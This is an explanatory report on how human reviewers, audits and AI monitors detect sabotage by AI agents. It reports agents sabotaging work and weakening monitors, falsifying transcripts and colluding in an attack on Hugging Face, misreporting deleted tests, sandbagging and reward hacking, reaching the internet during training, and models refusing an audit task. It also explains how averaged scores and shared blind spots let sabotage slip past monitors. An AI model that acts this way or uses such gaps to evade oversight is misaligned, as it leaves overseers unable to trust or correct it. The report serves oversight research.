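Such an experiment would take a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose that training raises the share of unfamiliar sabotage that reviewers catch from 35% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 170 judgments of unfamiliar sabotage in each group, or roughly 43 reviewers per group who each see four such sessions. If each reviewer also sees four sessions with kinds of sabotage covered in training, and sabotage makes up 5% of all sessions, each reviewer has to review 160 sessions. At 15 minutes per session, that would take each reviewer 40 hours, and sabotage would still be far more common than it probably is in real work.

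The researchers could save time by making sabotage more common in the test, but reviewers would then probably be more willing to flag it than they are at work. They should also test everyone again a few months later, after some have gone back to working with an automated monitor and others without one. The second test would show whether the effect of the training had lasted and whether working with the monitor had weakened it.

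## Audits, incidents and usage records

Experiments with planted sabotage are expensive, but companies already have records of people overseeing agents in the course of their work. Some come from audits and investigations, and others from logs of what users approve and interrupt. The conditions are usually more realistic than in experiments, but with a few exceptions, nobody knows how much the reviewers missed.

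### A blind audit of five models

Before Anthropic releases a model, it looks for signs that the model might work against the company or its users. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether this kind of audit would catch a saboteur. They prepared five closely related versions of Claude, all with inside knowledge of Anthropic's code. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, breaking code or answering questions unhelpfully. Two of the three had learned mainly from subtle examples and the other from blatant ones, but all three sometimes committed sabotage that was clearly deliberate. The researchers hadn't trained any of them to hide from an audit.

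An AI agent acting as an automated auditor then tested the five models in staged tasks and conversations. It used about 700 different instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. It summarised each transcript, scored it for various kinds of bad behaviour, and wrote an overall report on each model. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the paper who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide from this material which models were saboteurs.

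Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries, or once in ten if the guesser knew there were three saboteurs, so the score alone is not strong evidence. The examples he found are more convincing. In one transcript, the model had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It removed the program's list of things to look for and reported that the program was fixed. In another, the model's private reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

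One of the harmless models also looked suspicious at first because it had written a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman could not substantiate any other clear sabotage by that model, so he left it under suspicion without calling it a saboteur. In a real audit, the team would have investigated it further.

### How averages hid two saboteurs

Without Bowman, the automated auditor exposed only the blatant saboteur among the three. It correctly described the other two models' sabotage in nearly all of its summaries of single transcripts, and gave those transcripts high scores. But its overall reports left this evidence out, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models.

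A few transcripts of sabotage barely change a model's average score. Suppose an auditor scores 2,000 transcripts of one model from 1 to 10. Ordinary transcripts average 2, and ten transcripts contain open sabotage and score 9. Those ten raise the model's average from 2 to just 2.035. In the real audit, even the harmless models behaved erratically more often than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases, and this other bad behaviour could hide such a small difference. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones.

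Bowman instead read the transcripts with the highest scores, and found many of the incriminating examples among those that scored high for bizarre behaviour unprompted by the conversation. This probably worked because a judge can tell that an action is out of place without knowing what it was for. Emptying a monitor's list of warning signs to fix a memory problem, for example, is odd whether the model was malicious or confused. To give the same transcript a high score for sabotage, the judge must already have found the right explanation, which a reviewer who sorts by oddness can work out later.

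It is less clear how much of this success came from human skill. A company could easily program an automated auditor to reread its highest-scoring transcripts and put them at the top of its report. A person would then mainly have to judge whether an odd transcript showed malice or confusion and decide where to look next.

The conditions also favoured Bowman. He was a single expert who knew he was looking for saboteurs. Three of the five models were saboteurs, a far higher share than any company would expect. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

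Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only works slightly worse than it could to be much harder to catch. None of its transcripts would look bizarre, so sorting them would not help. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance over many tasks with what it should be able to do. Averages hid two of the saboteurs in this audit, but they might be the only evidence against such a model. A model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it is over.

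An auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 was in some ways harder than Bowman's task, because teams had to find a specific goal rather than sort models into two groups. The model's hidden goal was to please the scoring system used in its training, and it had learned not to admit this. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data all identified the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This suggests that access to the right material can matter as much as ability, but the evidence isn't firm because only one team lacked that access.

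### Half a second at login

The best-known case of someone noticing subtle sabotage in software involved a human saboteur. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. A person using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years and gained enough trust to publish new versions. Two of those versions, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor, which is hidden code that lets an outsider into a computer. Both reached test versions of several Linux systems.

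Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these versions came out. He was measuring small differences in the database's speed and wanted the computer to do as little else as possible. He noticed that attempts to log in to the computer used a surprising amount of processor time, even when they failed, and that an attempt now took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the extra time to code from XZ Utils. He also remembered that automated tests of the database had produced strange memory errors a few weeks earlier, after a software update. He published a warning on 29 March 2024.

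Freund wrote in the warning that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. But he knew how a login normally behaves and how to find out what a slow program is doing. The case is therefore a better example of the value of knowing a system than of security experience. The saboteur also couldn't explain the delay away, because Freund had measured it himself.

Richard Jones, a developer at the Linux software company Red Hat, had also seen the memory errors that the backdoor caused. He later said that he had worked with the saboteur to fix them. He took them for an ordinary bug, which such errors nearly always are, but Freund had a second oddity to connect them with. Freund has said that his discovery depended on a lot of coincidences. Many other people must have run the same versions, and an engineer who wasn't measuring anything that day could easily have ignored a half-second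 delay.

Overseers of agents can create similar opportunities by running what an agent has built and comparing its speed, memory use and network connections with those of the previous version. This would not expose sabotage that changes a result without using extra resources. It is also hard to know what is normal for a system that agents rewrite every week.

### Flies in a laboratory

Knowing what is normal also helped the scientists Passi and Singh observed during fieldwork. The laboratory's team gives AI agents ordinary computational biology tasks and checks whether the agents do them in a way scientists would accept.

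In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but when the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the range the team had set as correct and would have passed a check of the results alone. The same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with another fly.

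In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, who leads the project, begins with a simple graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check is quick and relies on Ryo's knowledge of flies rather than the agent's account of its work. Ryo also likes the agent to use a fixed speed above which a leg counts as moving, because he can see that threshold on the graph, though more sophisticated methods exist.

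Even so, Ryo's graph can't expose every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the lines on the graph still alternate. A saboteur who knew which graph Ryo checks would choose this kind of error.

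The agents in the laboratory made mistakes and took shortcuts, but Passi and Singh don't describe any of this as sabotage. The team was evaluating agents for research, so it had a reason to review steps that scientists in a hurry might leave unchecked once the figures looked right. Agents' records are often long enough to discourage people from reading them. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east.

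### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

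Their material consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two million tokens of English is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

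The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents searched the transcripts, often by directing further copies of the model, and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to inspect. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to trust much of the agents' work without checking it.

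Some of the analysis agents' mistakes went uncorrected for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too serious.

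People also adopt the explanation given in a trace, and the investigators risked getting that explanation second-hand from a summary. Another reason for caution was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific case of an analysis agent lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done such an investigation in six days without AI.

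One of the investigators' most useful steps was to test whether they had all the relevant transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, whose agents had written well over 95% of the messages.

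On the third visit, the investigators also learned from the larger set that a recurring name in the messages belonged to an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. They had previously assumed it referred to a phase of some project.

Reviewers can use the same test whenever somebody else has chosen what they see. They need a random sample from a second record that nobody filtered, such as a server's log. That record also has to be trustworthy. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out more careful ones.

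OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

### What nobody was looking at

Other incidents went unnoticed for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking part in a test in which it made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. That period includes any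 time Anthropic spent investigating the tip after finding it.

The tip had never reached the police. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The site's filtering prevented any harm to the investigation, but left the police with no reason to ask who had sent the tip. Similarly, if a company's automated safeguards block a harmful action and nobody reads the log, the company is safe from that action but learns nothing about the agent that attempted it.

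Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had identified had minimal effect. The test in Philadelphia made such a mistake likely, and Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. But actual sabotage could have gone unnoticed for just as long if nobody was reading the transcripts.

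One of Anthropic's earlier break-ins into outside systems went undiscovered for even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, which was automated, found three incidents but missed this fourth one because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained the incident, which dated from January. Preparing for an outside review led to the discovery, though the company might have found the incident anyway.

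Two of the three organisations whose systems were affected in the first group of incidents hadn't detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to the computer security news site CyberScoop.

In these cases, better reviewers would have made little difference. The share of sabotage a company catches is the share that reaches reviewers multiplied by the share of those cases that they recognise. If 30% of sabotaged sessions reach reviewers, who recognise 80% of them, the company catches 24%. Perfect reviewers would raise this to 30%. If the original reviewers saw every session and remained as accurate, they would catch 80%. In practice they would have less time for each session, so the gain would be smaller.

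### Do experienced users oversee better?

Most people who oversee agents are users at work rather than auditors or investigators, and software records what they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

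More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to step in.

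The Decoder, a news site about AI, interpreted the same figures differently and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did not intervene in about 91% of turns.

Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. At the time, Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default, so new users may not have changed the setting yet.

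The change of setting could even account for the whole rise in interruptions, without anyone having become a better judge of when to interrupt. People who approve every action can stop one by refusing it, but once they turn approval off, they can only interrupt. Suppose that everyone, experienced or not, interrupts 1% of turns with approval on and 21% with it off. The overall rate would then be 5% if approval is off in 20% of turns, and 9% if it is off in 40%. The 1% and 21% rates are invented to fit the totals, and the real difference between the two settings may well be smaller.

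The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. They may have differed from the average user from the start.

Users seem to interrupt agents mainly to help them, rather than out of suspicion. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The five most common reasons cover about two thirds of the sample, and none of them is a concern that the agent was doing something harmful. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.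 The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how well people would notice sabotage. The logs also don't show which turns were harmful, so they can't be used to calculate what share of harmful turns users caught.

### What users refuse

Claude Code users approve almost every permission request, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. Users have opinions about plans because a plan comes before the work begins and concerns what they want. Many of the rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so they may not show that users would notice a harmful step in a plan they liked.

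Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The AI took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where an automated classifier decided. But users chose the setting themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

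The test with 1,053 paid testers is easier to interpret, because every tester faced one planted dangerous command and the classifier judged the same commands. The testers got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Readers can also work out from the published counts how far the two checks overlapped.

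| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human check would be most valuable for the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but the testers refused only six of them (about 5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. So the commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently harder for people too. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might do better.

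### How often agents misbehave

A reviewer can choose a better threshold for flagging misconduct if they know roughly how common it is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misconduct. These were overselling, in which an agent makes false or overconfident claims about its work, and evading monitoring, in which it weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission. An AI judge assessed each transcript against detailed criteria, which Zhang's team had refined with particular care to avoid false alarms. The judge called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

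In a public collection of sessions, the judge found severe evasion in 1.9% and severe overselling in 1.8%, about 90 sessions each. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, a gap far too large to be chance. The staff may have given agents different tasks, used different models or supervised them more closely, but we can't tell from the figures which of these mattered. Because rates can differ this much between groups, a company that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it.

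In one of the sessions, an agent updating a set of tests failed to convert one and deleted it, then said in its summary that the tests had been converted. It had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before writing the summary, so a user would have easily found it there but missed it by reading only the summary. A deliberate saboteur would have good reason to leave the deletion out of both.

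Rates of around 2% are about 20 times the illustrative 0.1% base rate for sabotage used earlier. But they cover misconduct that an AI judge could recognise from a transcript, and most of it was probably not sabotage. If these collections contain any truly subtle sabotage, most of it is probably in sessions that the judge passed. The rates also don't measure how often users noticed the misconduct.

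### Estimating what nobody found

People can only study sabotage that somebody noticed. Freund found one backdoor, but nobody can count the ones that remain undiscovered, or say whether the people who missed them knew their systems as well as he knew his. If experts seem to make most discoveries, this could be because they are good at noticing sabotage or because they do most of the looking.

Statisticians have a method for estimating how many cases two separate searches have both missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry a mark. If one reviewer finds 20 bad sessions, another finds 15, and ten are the same, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's cases. The second reviewer has then presumably found about half of all cases, which makes the total about 30. In general:

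estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

The method assumes that a case which is hard for one search to catch is no harder than average for the other. When this is false, it can underestimate how many cases both searches missed. This happened in Anthropic's test of the paid testers, where the true total is known. The testers refused 143 dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 937, including 137 that the testers also refused. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 978 dangerous commands. The two checks together caught 943, which implies that about 35 escaped both, but the actual number was 110.

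With subtle sabotage the error could be much larger, since a capable saboteur tries to produce work that looks normal to every reviewer. Anthropic's second, much wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. That is good evidence about similar incidents, but AI models did much of the reading in both searches, so anything they tend to overlook would be missing from both.

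Finding no sabotage in an audit is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers can miss cases. If a reviewer who would recognise every case finds none in 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, the true rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the reviewer would recognise only one case in ten, that limit rises to about 3%. Auditors can estimate the share a reviewer recognises by planting examples of sabotage, but only if the examples are about as hard to notice as real sabotage.

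## Choosing and organising reviewers

An employer can also use planted cases to choose reviewers. Job titles and years of service are easier to check, but they are less closely related to how well people detect problems.

### Titles, years and work samples

A job title is a useful sign of a reviewer's skill when the job teaches the cues that matter. Pathologists recognised blast cells much better than students did, but police officers detect lies hardly better than anyone else. When choosing someone to oversee agents, "engineer on the payments team" is probably a better sign than "AI reviewer", because the engineer has had to make the payment system work. The evidence for this is moderate and comes mostly from other occupations.

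Years of service is the criterion for choosing reviewers with the weakest support. Passport officers with long careers matched faces no better than new ones, and experience explained only 2% of the differences between electricity network controllers. A reviewer needs enough time with a system to learn what is normal, but there is little reason to prefer 20 years of experience to five.

In a scored work sample, candidates review realistic sessions, some of which contain planted sabotage. This method has the best support of the three, because people differed widely in face matching and kept their ranking when retested. It still depends on an analogy, since someone who finds planted sabotage may not find real sabotage.

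The test has to be fairly long. Suppose one candidate would catch 60% of sabotaged sessions in the long run and another 40%. If the test contains five sabotaged sessions, the weaker candidate will do at least as well as the stronger one 37% of the time. With 20 sabotaged sessions, this falls to 13%. A test with 20 sabotaged and 20 harmless sessions takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. That is a lot for a job interview, but reasonable when hiring for a permanent post.

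Employers should score candidates on sensitivity (d′) rather than hits alone. A candidate who catches 90% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 40% of the harmless sessions has a d′ of about 1.5. One who catches 70% and wrongly flags 5% has a d′ of about 2.2. If the second candidate accepted as many false alarms as the first, they would catch about 97% of the sabotage.

Testing candidates before hiring could greatly increase how much sabotage reviewers catch. Suppose that at a given false alarm rate, candidates catch 50% of sabotage on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An employer who gives them all the 20-session test and hires the top quarter would get reviewers who catch about 65%. The 15-point figure is invented, and testing will help less if candidates differ less.

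### The owner, the specialist and the newcomer

Suppose an agent is asked to tidy up payment code and also removes the rule that a second employee must approve large refunds. The engineer who owns the system may notice at once that the rule is gone. A security specialist would ask who could now take money out. A newcomer might wonder why a tidying job changed the refund rules.

A system's owners know what belongs in it and how it usually behaves. Andres Freund's discovery of the XZ backdoor and the fly laboratory's checks both depended on this kind of knowledge. But owners are also good at finding innocent explanations for anomalies, and an owner who assigned the task may want it finished. Owners are best suited to approving important changes before they take effect, because reviewers at that stage have little time to learn how the system works.

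Security specialists are used to asking what an action makes possible. In the code review experiments, people found more security flaws when told to look for them, and paying regular attention to security also helped. This is good evidence that a focus on security helps reviewers find known types of flaw, but weak evidence that it helps them find sabotage that looks like an ordinary calculation mistake. Specialists seem best suited to judging flagged sessions and leading audits, where they have time to ask the owner what is normal.

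The case for newcomers comes mainly from industrial emergencies, in which people who arrived late often made the correct diagnosis. Those people knew the work but were new to the situation. A fresh view didn't help the trainee nurse, who was new to the work and thought a septic baby was merely cold. An experienced engineer from another team is therefore a better choice than a junior one, and would be most useful as a second reader of cases that the first reviewer considers settled.

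| Reviewer | Likely blind spot | Most suitable job | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the system | Changes that fit a familiar explanation | Approving high-stakes changes | Moderate: several real cases and indirect experiments |
| Security specialist | Harm in the system's ordinary logic | Judging flagged sessions, leading audits | Moderate for known flaws, weak for sabotage |
| Experienced newcomer | Missing steps that only insiders would expect | Second reading of settled cases | Weak: observations of emergencies |

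### What two reviewers catch together

Two reviewers who each catch half of all sabotage will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, because the second will catch half of what the first misses. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) similarly calculates that two people who each catch 70% would together catch 91%, and three would catch 97.3%, but warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent.

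One reason is that some cases are harder than others for everyone. The table shows four pairs of reviewers who each catch 50% of cases on their own.

| How the two reviewers' misses are related | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They miss exactly the same cases | 50% | 50% |
| Both catch 90% of the easier half of cases and 10% of the harder half | 41% | 59% |
| Their misses are independent | 25% | 75% |
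| One catches 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, and the other does the reverse | 9% | 91% |

In the second row, the second reviewer adds only nine percentage points because both reviewers struggle with the same cases, even though they never talk to each other. In the last row, the reviewers have different strengths and together catch more than they would if their misses were independent. An owner and a security specialist may come closer to this than two specialists with the same training. A company can check how much two reviewers' misses overlap by giving both the same 40 sessions with planted sabotage. If each misses 20, they would share about ten misses if their misses were independent. If they share 18, the second reviewer catches only two sessions that the first missed, which hardly justifies a second salary.

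A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions and the company investigates every session that either one flags, it could end up investigating almost 10% of the harmless sessions.

People may also put in less effort when they know someone else will check the same work, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek tested this in two experiments that imitated mammogram reading. In each, participants searched images for rare targets, about 20 of them alone and 40 in pairs, one after the other. When the second person couldn't see what the first had marked, neither loafed. Those in pairs searched longer than those working alone, found more targets and raised more false alarms.

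When the second person could see the first one's marks, they spent significantly less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first person and raised fewer false alarms, and the pair still found more than someone working alone. Open second checks therefore still help, but a blind check gives the second person more reason to search the parts the first didn't mark. This is another reason for an agent session's second reviewer to work without seeing the first one's notes.

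Pairs don't always do better than individuals. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which teams of two noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked automated decisions less when they shared the job. In one study, they checked so much less that the pair's combined checking was no better than one person's. Monitoring an autopilot or a chemical plant is more like watching an agent live than checking Cymek's images is. In another study, people checked a document less thoroughly after a highly reliable colleague had checked it, but not after an unreliable one had. An automated monitor with a good record could make human reviewers less thorough in the same way.

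Klein (2006), in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, argues that a team can watch more cues and draw on more kinds of expertise than any one member, but can also hide early signs of trouble, so it won't necessarily beat an individual. Sometimes people notice a problem and keep quiet. Three of the code reviewers in an earlier experiment had seen a serious flaw but weren't confident enough to report it, and Cymek cites interviews in which hospital staff described deferring to authority when they double-checked medication. A junior reviewer should be able to send a case for investigation without first persuading a senior one.

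### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company's agents run 200,000 sessions a week and an automated monitor flags 1% of them. Reviewing the 2,000 flagged sessions at ten minutes each takes 333 hours. If each reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on this, the company needs about 11 reviewers.

The false alarm rate largely determines this number. If 0.1% of sessions contain sabotage, there are 200 such sessions a week, and a monitor that catches 80% of them produces 160 correct flags. The rest of its flags are false alarms. The table assumes a catch rate of 80% throughout, although a real monitor would usually catch less sabotage if its owners set it to flag fewer sessions.

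| False alarm rate | Sessions flagged per week | Reviewers needed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 360 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.92% (the example above) | 2,000 | 11 | 8% |
| 5% | 10,150 | 56 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 20,140 | 112 | 0.8% |

Reviewers' workloads differ widely between companies. At Anthropic in early 2026, a monitor flagged about 10,000 sessions a week, and other models did most of the sorting. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got only about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity level. Reviewing those alerts at ten minutes each would take less than eight hours a week.

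A low number of alerts could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is a fairly easy test, because employees mostly report incidents obvious enough for them to notice.

Choosing better reviewers may be more effective than hiring more of them. In the 11-person example, reviewers who recognise half of the 160 sabotaged sessions they receive would catch 80 a week. Adding a second blind review by people with the same strengths and weaknesses would raise this to about 94, as in the second row of the earlier table, but would require twice as many reviewers. If selection raised the hit rate to 65%, the original 11 would catch 104. Adding a second reviewer with complementary strengths would raise the total the most,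 to about 146. These figures depend on invented hit rates, but they suggest that a company should test its reviewers before it hires more of them.

### AI auditors and their false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate is realistic for today's AI monitors. METR (2025) published 10,919 agent transcripts, many labelled by people, to test how well such monitors find misbehaviour. Some transcripts showed reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and others showed sandbagging, in which it deliberately does worse than it could. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the transcripts that contained misbehaviour. METR concluded that such monitors can be useful if people have time to review some false alarms.

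In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to do the task, so a company that relies on one model as its auditor may need a substitute.

The sandbagging result is more relevant to sabotage, but it is probably too optimistic. METR searched its records for natural examples and found none except a few agents that gave up early. It therefore told a model to underperform or sabotage tasks, then edited mentions of these instructions out of the model's reasoning. METR warns that these cases are often obvious. Monitors also needed to read the model's reasoning to detect them well, and a capable saboteur might not write down its plans.

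A news report on the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. For instance, an auditor that caught nearly all bad sessions and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest would produce roughly that ratio if 2% of 100,000 sessions were bad. If only 0.1% were bad, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every 100 catches.

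Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not good enough where it is essential to catch almost every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate is possible because the auditor's errors can be subtracted:

share of bad sessions = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

If an auditor catches 80% of bad sessions, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6.5% of all sessions, then (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%, of sessions are bad. Zhang found severe overselling in public coding sessions at about this rate. But the method is unreliable when sabotage is rare. If 0.1% of sessions are bad, the auditor flags 5.075% of them all, and someone who believed the false alarm rate was 5.1% instead of 5% would get an estimate below zero.

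Developers can also accidentally train an auditor to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an AI auditor for concerning findings, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They had to include harmless models in its training to keep false alarms low.

### Where to spend expert time

Human experts are usually the scarcest part of a control protocol, which is a set of checks and restrictions meant to prevent an agent from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes one way to divide the work of auditing generative AI. Software flags suspicious answers, and a person confirms or dismisses each flag. Software then drafts reports and groups the findings, and the people responsible for the system decide what the patterns mean. With agents, the reviewer would also need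 to check the draft report against the agent's trace, because METR's investigators found that AI summaries can repeat an agent's own account of its behaviour.

Giving every flagged session ten minutes is probably a poor use of time. The 11 reviewers could instead spend two minutes on each of the 2,000 sessions, which would take about 67 hours and leave 266, enough for 80 minutes on each of the 200 most suspicious. Forensic face examiners did much better when they had more time, and programmers who fixed hidden defects had spent longer on the task. The plan works only if reviewers can rank the sessions sensibly after two minutes on each, which a company should test with planted cases.

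Reviewers should also spend some time on sessions that the monitor passed. Reviewing 200 of these a week would take one more person. In the example, the monitor misses 40 sabotaged sessions a week among about 198,000, so a year of random checks would include only about two of them. Random review on this scale can reveal common misconduct that the monitor misses, but it will rarely find sabotage directly.

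Random audits might discourage sabotage. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies the economics of law enforcement to AI agents. In the standard theory, a penalty deters misconduct if the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit exceeds the gain. If an agent gains 10 points from cheating, and auditors check 1% of sessions and always detect cheating, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 points. People may be unable to pay such large penalties, but an AI company can build them into an agent's training objective.

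Gans and Holden find that rare audits can work if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which sessions will be audited. If an agent can erase the evidence, the company has to make concealment harder or make cheating less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping. They also show that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden, so a drop in cases found could mean that agents are behaving better or hiding violations better. This is a theoretical result about agents that respond to incentives, and an agent whose goals differ from its training objective might not be deterred.

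Automated checks should do most of the reviewing where there are many decisions, little time for each, and a clear rule or record to compare them with. They can count skipped tests or compare an agent's report with a server's log thousands of times a day. According to TechSpot, though, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman warned that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Experts are more useful for judging intent, investigating conflicts between records, and designing planted cases that show where the automated checks fail.

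### Authority to stop

Noticing a problem quickly is of little use if nobody can stop the agent. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

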